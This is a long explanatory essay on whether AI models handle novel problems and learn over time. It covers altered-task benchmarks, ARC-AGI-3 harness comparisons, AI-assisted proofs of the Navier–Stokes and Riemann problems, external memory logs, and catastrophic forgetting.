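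A low score shows that a model failed in a particular setup. To conclude that it lacks the ability to discover rules, one first has to rule out other causes. Ning and colleagues did this on eight public Witness games by telling the models the rules:

| Model | No help | General advice | The rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

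Opus 5 and Astra played almost perfectly once they knew the rules, so their difficulty on these games was finding the rules. Qwen could hardly play even with the rules, so we can't infer much from its low score about whether it could have discovered them. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same pattern as the stronger models on their text games. When they gave it the rules, its wins rose from 18 to 69 out of 70.

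Other researchers have begun to guard against genre training as well as leaks. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses 20 private families of games because models may know the public ARC-AGI-3 games. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), AI agents wrote 28 candidate games with new mechanics, but no person has played them, so there is no human baseline. Epoch AI doesn't disclose which well-known game its *Mystery Game Puzzles* come from. This makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test, but outsiders also can't judge how unfamiliar the puzzles are.

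## Evidence about new problems from outside ARC

In 2023 GPT-4 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it made many mistakes when Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues told it that the numbers were in base 9. Three years later, models were helping to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Neither task could be done by remembering the answer. Wu's team had changed a familiar task so that the remembered answer was wrong, and nobody had yet found the proofs, so they could not have been in any training data.

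### Familiar tasks with one assumption changed

For *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks and wrote a second version of each, which needed the same kind of reasoning under an unusual assumption. In one, a model had to work out what a Python program would do if the first item in a list were number 1 instead of number 0. In another, it had to judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine, so a sum that looks the same has a different answer:

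```
base 10:   27 + 62  =  89
base 9:    27 + 62  =  100
```

In the second line, 7 + 2 makes nine, which gives a 0 and 1 to carry. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. A model that answers 89 has reverted to ordinary arithmetic.

The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that a model had understood the changed assumption. GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though generally better than chance. So they had learned something more general than a list of answers, but they applied it best under the usual conditions. GPT-4 also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses, although someone who understands carrying should find base 9 about as easy as base 8.

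The next year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered GSM8K, a well-known collection of school maths problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 new sets of 100 problems by changing the names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new sets than on the originals, as one would expect if they had trained on the originals. But GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, but that proves little by itself, because the score of a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would typically vary by about four points through luck.

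Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Scores fell by as much as 65 points, and OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models to reason at length, lost 17.5 points. School problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so training encourages models to use every number, and they did so here regardless of what the remark meant.

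### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers tested models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

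*The Illusion of Thinking* found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but that every model scored zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Their scores still collapsed when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle. The paper concluded that such models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

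Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer.

One explanation was that the models ran out of tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, fifteen discs need some 330,000, and the models were limited to 64,000. This can't be the whole explanation, because ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens and the models failed there too. Small errors may account for some of those failures. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% it will almost never do so. Lawsen also reported that models did well when he asked them for a short program that prints the moves, but that program is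 in many textbooks, so a model could have remembered it.

His other objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the Apple team wrongly counted these cases as failures. This error doesn't affect the version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that version even though it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. The most plausible explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi is far more common in training data.

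Companies have since replaced all the models in these three studies, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. In a similar but more recent test, a 2026 ARC study by Beger and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in most grids correctly but often failed when it had to use the same rule in other ways. The model ran at low effort, though, and newer models may do better.

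### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The institute would accept either a proof that this never happens or an example in which it does, and the example could include a smooth outside force.

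On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published such an example, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found it. About 10,000 copies of the model worked together and could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By Patel's estimate, that is about 650 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads before adulthood. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

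The broad strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the combined solution broke down. The force on each layer was smooth, but the total force was not, so their result did not meet the prize conditions. The remaining step, Quanta Magazine explains, was to build a similar stack with a smooth total force.

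OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They assigned some groups of agents to prove smoothness and others to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the solution. They later used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. But the prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and OpenAI doesn't describe anyone suggesting the missing step.

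A rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems had prompted OpenAI's effort. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same family of problems with several companies' models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes used a similar method, but Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the frictionless case independently and by totally different means. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work before they published it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. So the answer was new, but it is uncertain how much of the method was new.

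GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof passed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard smooth formula predicts about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the predicted number of primes up to X does not grow much faster than the square root of X, which is 1,000 when X is one million. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude.

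It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler number system. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation had few solutions. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and repeats each zero m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

```
number of solutions  ≤  d / m
```

With degree 100 and ten repeats, for example, there can be at most ten solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, and no one knew how to do anything like that with whole numbers.

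*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, one of them itself new, and he found the corresponding situation for the primes. This led him and Claude to a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates a repeated zero. Claude then suggested using about √X links for a sum up to X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

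Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing this took. The result was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists had already written in Lean's standard library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

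A single invalid step would have invalidated the proof, so a system built around a language model can evidently do exact work far longer than 1,023 disc moves. It had one advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Apple test, because Lean reports mistakes that a model can then correct.

### How often models fail at open problems

Spectacular proofs don't show how often models fail. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that only 1–2% of recorded AI attempts at Erdős problems, the hundreds of open questions left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, had succeeded, mostly on the easier ones. In August, OpenAI announced that an early version of its model Astra had solved ten major problems, and that finding the solutions had cost about $2,000 in tokens. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that the model had failed at others. Mowshowitz quotes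 both statements in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to measure the success rate properly in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours, no human help, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

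GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. The whole run cost at most $20,400 per model.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by October 29. Many came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So a failure at $300 often didn't mean that AI couldn't solve the problem. Having to write in Lean also makes the benchmark harder than the mathematics alone, because a model may have to formalise standard results that the Lean library lacks.

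These failure rates remove much of the apparent conflict with the altered-problem tests. Altered school problems measure how reliably a model does easy tasks, usually in one try, while an open problem needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail. A system can therefore prove something no person has proved and still be unreliable at tasks most people can do. The two sets of results also come from different models, so Alpöge's version of Claude may not get the kiwi problem wrong.

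### A search with a checker

Critics can accept all these proofs and still deny that they show general intelligence. Mathematics gives a system an exact goal, and Lean provides a reliable way to check whether a proof meets it. Few jobs offer either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Patel's complaint about his video editor is similar. In January, Chollet and colleagues had said that existing methods could reliably automate tasks that training covers well and a checker can verify, and they could argue that proofs fit this description.

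Defenders can answer that a checker rejects wrong proofs but doesn't show where to find the right one. An argument with 100 steps and only ten options at each step could take 10^100 forms. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens, enough to try only a tiny fraction of that many, so they must have had a good sense of which ideas were promising. By OpenAI's account, the agents also had their argument before Astra spent 17 hours putting it into Lean, so they hadn't found it by submitting candidates to Lean until one passed.

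This answer refutes the claim that the proofs came from brute force. It doesn't show that the same judgement would work where feedback is slow or vague, because a model may have learned to recognise promising ideas by training on huge numbers of checkable problems. Only evidence from other kinds of work could show whether the judgement carries over.

### Inventing concepts

Mathematicians value new concepts at least as much as new proofs, and they call the work of developing these concepts theory building. Nobody could subtract three from two, for example, until someone thought of negative numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that many had expected the Riemann hypothesis to require theory building. Terence Tao of UCLA told Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a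 new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

Tao said this before the proof existed, so it is a fair test. Either the proof contains an important new idea, or he and many of his colleagues had misjudged what existing tools could do.

Experts can't yet tell how new the ideas in the November proof are. In October, one of OpenAI's models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in that proof, which people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to know how much of it was theory building. The machine-written explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Kevin Buzzard, who helped check the proof, told reporters that mathematicians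 know it is correct but don't know what it is.

For some critics, this is the main objection. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the proof to a helicopter landing on top of Everest, which would be a triumph of engineering but not of mountaineering. Her comparison is about the purpose of mathematics and has little bearing on whether models can handle new problems, since the helicopter does reach the top. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers to compare the proof to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players in 2016. That comparison implies that a system can have an original idea before people understand why it works.

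But new ideas and new combinations of old ones are hard to tell apart, as Adamczewski and Bloom warn, and experts may need a long time to decide. If Claude connected parts of number theory that nobody had thought to connect, that would fit Tao's description, and it would also be hard to describe as automating well-covered work.

### New answers, new methods and new questions

"Novel" can therefore mean three things, and the evidence differs for each.

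| Evidence | New answer | New method | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tasks, 2023–2025 | Yes, but models were often wrong | Not needed | No |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Partly; the strategy was Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Probably, but experts are still studying it | No |
| The 68 Erdős problems | Yes; Astra found 2 for at most $300 each | Varies by problem | No |

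Chollet defines a task as novel if neither the system nor its designers had met its solution before, which is the first meaning. Models have solved extremely difficult problems that are novel by that standard, so the claim that they fail at anything outside their training data is false. The altered tasks were much easier, but models still made mistakes on them, which shows that models were once unreliable at finding new answers even when the method was simple.

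Critics who now ask for new methods are asking for more than they did before. That is legitimate if they acknowledge the change. The Riemann proof may soon meet this demand too.

People chose all the questions. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and Bloom picked the Erdős problems. Claude is the named author of an August paper on Riemann's zeta function (Claude, 2026), but Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that judging which questions matter will become the scarce human skill. But most human mathematicians also spend their careers on questions that someone else asked, and this isn't considered a failing.

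Models do come up with smaller questions when they write long proofs, because they have to choose which intermediate statements to try. Nobody knows whether they could come up with a question as fruitful as the Riemann hypothesis, partly because this is hard to test. Mathematicians needed decades to discover how many other problems depended on the hypothesis, whereas a computer can check a proof in a day.

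## Whether longer context and saved notes amount to learning

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. But it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI was puzzled by this and examined some of the model's ARC-AGI-3 games. It concluded that much of the trouble came from how little the test software let the model remember.

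### What the official setup threw away

Sol reasons privately before it acts, and ARC Prize's software deleted this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each of a picture's 4,096 cells takes one character, the conversation could hold at most 42 pictures, but a whole game usually takes hundreds of actions.

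OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping Sol's private reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

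Both runs used the same weights and games, and neither setting gives the model any information about the games. So part of what had looked like an inability to learn was memory loss caused by the test software. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so how much each contributed is unknown. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to blame the setup, since it ends its report by recommending its own newer programming interface. And it had trained Sol to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so Sol may depend on that more than another model would.

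### Two scores for one model

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize published the whole set of results (the costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
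| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved Astra's score by 45 points on the Standard harness but by only three on the Provider Adapter harness. Astra scored far higher on the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning than on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. In games it solved under both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

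The bottom row complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or no hidden reasoning for the harness to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from how the harness handles the rest of the history. Oddly, Astra also did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps with hidden reasoning switched off, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation.

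According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's reasoning "between requests", where a request is a single call to the model during a game. Each game on the official leaderboard is an independent run, and nothing passes from one game to another, although some press coverage gave the impression that the adapter carried Astra's memory across separate attempts at the test. Astra could therefore remember what it had tried twenty moves earlier in the same game, but it couldn't draw on practice from an earlier attempt.

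The size of the gap varies by model. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the Standard harness and 97.5% with its provider's own settings, a difference of almost 48 points. The difference was about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and only about 16 for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal gives Claude's Standard score as 81.2%, slightly above the earlier figure of 79%. All three models can learn the games when the software manages their memory, but they differ considerably in how well they manage it themselves.

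### Which score counts

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize allowed no special software in its official results. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build systems around it. It also expected the best ideas from such systems to be built into the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. The Standard harness still follows this policy, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

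After OpenAI's July experiment, Chollet was more specific about what he would allow. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He grants that this creates "a potential parity issue", because companies offer different settings, but he accepts that as long as they report the settings and the cost. Parity was already in dispute, partly over whether ARC Prize had disadvantaged Sol by testing it through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

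Critics attribute Astra's result to the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% as the model's score, while The Next Web argues that the score belongs to an assembled system and that OpenAI sells a model. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, but the harness doesn't explain much of the result. OpenAI had given Sol much the same two settings in July, and Sol reached only 38.3% on public games, while Astra scored above 96% on hidden games at every level of effort. Most of the difference between those two results has to come from the model.

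The Provider Adapter seems the more natural choice for a comparison with people, because the human testers kept their thoughts from one key press to the next. The Standard harness instead tests whether a model can identify what it will need later and write it down. No setup can keep everything in context during a job that lasts for months, so the lower Standard score may better indicate how a model would perform in such a job.

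### Keeping the whole record in a file

A model doesn't have to decide what to keep if the software keeps everything. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, the one in which Astra built its tools for the maze game. After each action, the software adds the new picture, the action, the score and the model's plan to a text file. The model searches this file with ordinary programming tools, for example by listing every action that changed the score. It never reads the file from beginning to end. Faisal reports that Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026 for an approach that fits this description.

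The comparison that matters is with the same coding agent without the log. That agent could still write its own notes and run programs, and with GPT-5.5 it averaged 24.0% on the public games. With the log it averaged 41.2%. Fox and colleagues then took tools away to see what the gain depended on:

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the log | 23.1% |
| Also search it for patterns of text | 27.2% |
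| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

A complete record helped little when the model could only read it. The largest gain came with access to Python, but Python also helps a model plan routes and simulate the game, so not all of those eleven points are due to better memory.

Two further experiments isolate the effect of memory more clearly. When Fox and colleagues deleted the agent's own files after every call, the score of the version with the log barely changed (40.7%), while that of the version without it fell to 19.9%. They also made compaction start at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, so the model had far less text in its context. The version with the log scored 44.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the version without it got steadily worse as the limit fell. So a model that can search its history doesn't seem to need a very long context window,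 at least for games of this length. This is a difficulty for both sides of the debate about context, since much of Amodei's case relied on the window growing and much of Patel's on that growth being too expensive.

The log helped most in games whose rules aren't obvious from the screen. In m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks at once, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In cd82, the game with the paint and the container, the agent did about equally well with and without the log.

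Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an extreme version of this approach. Its published code creates a new agent for each call, so Claude Opus 5 had to get almost everything it knew about a game's past from files. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games and completed every level. Strands compares its 99.95% with the 30.2% that Opus 5 scored in the official test, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the official one is for the hidden games. Strands also had an incentive to make its product look good. Still, the result shows that a model can complete a long game even when it starts afresh on each call, if the saved record is good enough.

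### Notes, programs and surprises

Unlike PRO-LONG, which stores what happened, Schema stores the model's theory of the rules. Besides replacing Schema's program with prose, Zeng and colleagues removed other parts one at a time and tested each version on the same ten games. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 72.9% to 62.3% without the check against past events, and to 59.2% without the tools for planning inside the program.

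Removing the part that stops a plan when a prediction fails lowered the score most, to 52.4%. In the second level of ls20, the agent assumed it could reuse the single-use refuelling stations. It kept going for 42 actions after its program first failed to match the game, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of its actions came after a prediction in the current plan had failed. This behaviour fits well with Sutton's complaint that a language model isn't surprised by events. But the same model revised its theory and did much better when software interrupted it.

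Models differ in how much of this apparatus they need. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* compared four versions of an agent, all of which could run Python. With GPT-5.5, a version that kept its theory in plain text scored higher than one that had to maintain a program without a formal check. The version with simplification and checking scored highest at every setting, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the plain-text version finished every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Switching to a better model often raised the score more than improving how the agent took notes.

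Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize of 2026 with the Duck, a small open model that plays by writing Python in a live session. When the model's context fills up, the software deletes the oldest messages and keeps only the basic instructions and recent history. The Duck succeeded with this approach, although a similar one hurt Sol. The Python session may hold some of what the deleted messages contained. Tufa Labs credits the gains to image input and better base models, and found that hand-made tools hindered the model.

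### From hours to months

A game lasts hours at most, and Patel's complaint is about an editor who should improve over half a year. One obstacle is the cost of attention. In its standard form, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons:

```
100,000 tokens     →      5 billion comparisons
1,000,000 tokens   →    500 billion comparisons
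```

Ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Developers have designs that skip or compress many of them, but these designs may skip one that matters.

A long record also exceeds any current context window. In g50t, a small game without sound or video in which ghosts repeat the player's earlier paths, the PRO-LONG log of a single run passed 320,000 lines. Most lines are rows of 64 cells, and OpenAI's tokeniser turns each cell into about one token, so the log comes to roughly 20 million tokens, twenty times the maximum context window of the Claude models.

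A model may not use a text well even when it fits in the context window. Researchers call the decline in performance as the context fills up "context rot", and OpenAI mentions it as a slight disadvantage of the setup that kept Sol's window nearly full. The best models have become very good at finding things in long texts. Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens of context. The test hides eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. But according to The Next Web, Astra did worse than its predecessor on long-context reasoning in tests by the company Artificial Analysis.

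These results are compatible, because finding a passage is easier than drawing a conclusion from many passages. For example, if a client rejected three video clips without fully explaining why, an editor has to notice what the clips had in common, because no single sentence in the record gives the reason.

Context rot also can't have been the main problem in the PRO-LONG experiments, because the agent without a log did better with a longer context. Its score fell by more than five points when Fox and colleagues reduced the context of the model Kimi K3 from a million tokens to 100,000.

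Summaries save space, but the model has to choose what to leave out before it knows what will matter. Patel had this problem when Claude Code forgot why an improvement had been made and undid it. A complete log keeps everything, but the model has to think of the right search to find what it needs. In a game it can always search for changes in the score, whereas an editor who doesn't suspect that her client dislikes slow openings has no reason to search six months of messages for signs of it.

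### Learning from text and training on it

Critics often treat knowledge in the context window as inferior to knowledge in the weights. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested a closely related idea in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025). They invented sets of facts, so that the model's earlier training could not help, and either put them in the context window or trained the model further on them. Then they asked questions that required a small inference.

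Models generally handled reversals and simple deductions more flexibly when the relevant facts were in the context than when they had been trained on those facts. To take an invented example of a reversal, a model trained on the sentence "Marlow taught Tench" may fail to answer who Tench's teacher was. However, fine-tuned models could handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

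Moving facts that fit into the context window into the weights can therefore make a model worse at using them. This supports Amodei's side and fits Patel's concession that models learn efficiently from context. But the study covered facts and deductions, not skills like an editor's sense of timing. It also suggests that the two kinds of learning can work together. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model reason about the facts in context and added that reasoning to the training material, the trained models generalised better.

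### Getting better with practice

Few experiments have measured whether saved experience makes a model better the next time. Fox and colleagues did so with NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take more than 10,000 actions. An agent played five games in a row and kept its log from one to the next. The score estimates how likely a human player who had got that far would be to win. These are the averages of each agent's best game out of five:

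| | With the log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The best of five games will usually be better than the first by luck alone, so the rise over time proves little by itself. The difference between the columns is better evidence, because the log gave only a modest advantage in the first game, when there was nothing yet to remember. Kimi improved mostly in its fourth and fifth games. But all five games used the same dungeon, so the experiment can't distinguish getting better at NetHack from remembering where the stairs are. Such local knowledge is still useful, and much of what a new employee learns in the first month is similar.

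In the longest run, Zeng and colleagues had Astra in Schema explore MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 hidden gems and unexplained machinery, for 36 hours. They compared it with Astra in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. After 10,000 actions, both agents had visited 95 rooms. Over the next 10,000, Schema added 38 rooms and 13 gems, and Codex added 18 rooms and five gems. One would expect this pattern if accumulated knowledge explained Schema's lead, though a few runs can't establish this firmly. Schema ended with 33 gems in 27,819 actions. The top 50 human players had a median of 29 gems, and averaged about 66,000 actions and 37 hours of play.

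One episode comes close to what people ordinarily mean by learning. In an icy room at around action 2,600, Astra found that the player slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends, and it wrote this rule into its program. About 25,000 actions and at least 20 compactions later, it reached another ice maze in a different room, added the new layout to the program and computed a 38-move route to the gem. Every move went as the program predicted. By then, the context window probably held nothing from the first room except what the software had carried forward.

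The program also made later work cheaper, much as practice makes people faster. As long as the program's predictions hold, Schema carries out a plan without calling the model again. On the text games of *DiG-bench*, Schema cost more than the basic setup in the early levels but less, on average, in every level from the ninth to the fourteenth.

Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that goes a little further by letting a model revise its own instructions as well as store memories and reusable skills. The system started with an empty memory and got through the early and middle stages of two Pokémon games. All these runs took place in worlds with fixed rules that can be written as a program, and even a 36-hour run is shorter than a working week.

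### How the four complaints fare

Saved notes answer the complaint about lasting memory. A model can use in March what someone told it in January, without any change to its weights, if the software saved the information and the model finds it. Finding it is harder than saving it, but that is a search problem, and search has been improving quickly.

One form of Sutton's complaint about consequences, that events leave no lasting mark, looks weaker than it did. In Schema, a failed prediction leads the model to change its program, and the change can affect what it does thousands of actions later. Sutton could object that people built the mechanism that makes the model stop and notice the failure. Opus 4.8 took 58% of its actions after a failed prediction, which supports this objection. But Opus 4.8 is an older model, and Astra wrote its own program to check its predictions when it played the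 maze game in PRO-LONG.

Whether Astra is sample-efficient depends on whether we count its training data. Within a game, with the full history available, it needs less experience than the median person. Good memory is a large part of the reason, since Astra does much worse when it has to manage its own notes. This comparison excludes the trillions of tokens it read beforehand, which a longer context window does not reduce.

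Longer context does least to answer the complaint that models don't improve with practice. The evidence covers hours of play, in which the models carried forward a map, a rule or a piece of code. Much of what an editor learns could also be saved in a file, such as that one client hates slow openings or that a certain guest needs the pauses trimmed. But if part of her skill is a sense of when a joke has gone on too long, she may be unable to write it down in a form that would help anyone else, and a model would have to work it out from the examples every time it started work.

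Saved notes already do much of what learning does for knowledge that a model can write down and reuse, but some skills have so far come only from training. This distinction is more useful than reserving the word "learning" for changes in the brain or in the weights, as some people do, because that definition rules out longer context and notes whatever experiments show.

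## Whether models can update their weights while in use

If some skills come only from training, a developer could keep training a model after release, using the same algorithm that adjusted its weights before. But the weights that store new lessons also store old ones, so further training can damage skills the model learned earlier.

### How training on one task damages another

Take a network with a single weight, which it multiplies by its input. Task A wants the answer 2 when the input is 1, so training on A sets the weight to 2. Task B wants the answer 6 for the same input. Suppose each training step on B moves the weight halfway to the value B wants:

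```
                        weight    error on A    error on B
after training on A       2           0             4
step 1 on B               4           2             2
step 2 on B               5           3             1
step 3 on B               5.5         3.5           0.5
```

When a neural network trained on task A is then trained only on task B, it tends to get worse at A, because B's data contain no examples of A. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

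With one weight, the two tasks conflict. A large network has billions of weights, so some setting usually suits both tasks, but training on B alone may not find it. Suppose the model has a second input and a second weight, A's inputs are (1, 0) and B's are (1, 1), and the answers are still 2 and 6. The weights (2, 4) solve both tasks. But training on B from (2, 0) changes both weights equally and ends at (4, 2), which is right for B but gives 4 for A instead of 2.

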